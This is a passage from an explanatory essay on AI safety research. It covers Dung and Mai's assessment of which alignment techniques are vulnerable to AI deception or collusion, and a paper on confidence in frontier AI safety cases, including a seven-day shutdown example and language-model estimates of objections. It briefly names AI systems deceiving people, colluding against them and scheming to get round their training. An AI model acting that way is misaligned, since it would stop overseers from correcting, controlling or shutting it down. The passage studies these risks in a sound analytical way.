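These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They write that systems trained by iterated amplification might deceive people or work together against them, but their table lists the technique as not vulnerable to either problem. They also accept that their list of conditions is incomplete. But someone can find a weakness that several techniques share without knowing every other weakness. For example, if all of a developer's safeguards rely on people being able to judge an AI's answers, the developer needs good evidence that people can do this.

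### AI safety cases

Some developers and regulators hope to use safety cases to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines the argument that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm in question, known as an inability argument. It predicts that developers will need other arguments as AI improves, such as that they can control a dangerous system or that it can be trusted. A safety case based on a weak model's inability is therefore no evidence that a stronger model with that ability is safe, however well the weak model did in its tests.

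In the cyberattack example, one part of the argument is that if somebody used AI to launch a new type of attack, the developer could take the AI offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the system down. Each of these three claims needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, which makes six parts. The seventh is that there is no delay between the steps.

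To be 95 percent confident in the seven-day limit, the developer needs to be about 99.3 percent confident in each of the seven parts, since seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to about 5 percent. With the paper's made-up values, which range from 60 to 90 percent, overall confidence is 17 percent if the parts are independent. The theorist in the 2019 discussion wanted a small set of very likely assumptions, and this arithmetic shows how small the set and how likely the assumptions would have to be. The seven-day limit is also only a fragment of the safety case.

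Reliable figures for such a calculation may be hard to find. The researchers asked 50 copies of a language model to estimate the chance that various objections to the safety case were correct, then let them revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the other copies' answers. The estimates included 67 percent for the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19 percent for the objection that models might scheme to get round their training. Ten repetitions gave similar results, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. However, the method was better calibrated than a public forecasting site on a selected set of questions with known answers.

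The paper also recommends that outsiders look for flaws, because developers who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. It mentions a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

If developers can't dismiss a defeater and want to accept it as a remaining doubt, they need to judge how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. They can do this for a familiar type of attack, but not for one that nobody has imagined. They might watch for new attacks after they release the system, but their monitoring could miss an attack because it is new, and they can't judge the size of that doubt either.

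*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tentatively suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, that is, on arguing that people could cope with whatever happened. For instance, a company that keeps copies of its data offline can recover from many kinds of cyberattack without having foreseen them. This kind of argument can cover unlisted failures only if the damage is limited enough for people to recover, and Yudkowsky's argument is about failures from which nobody could.
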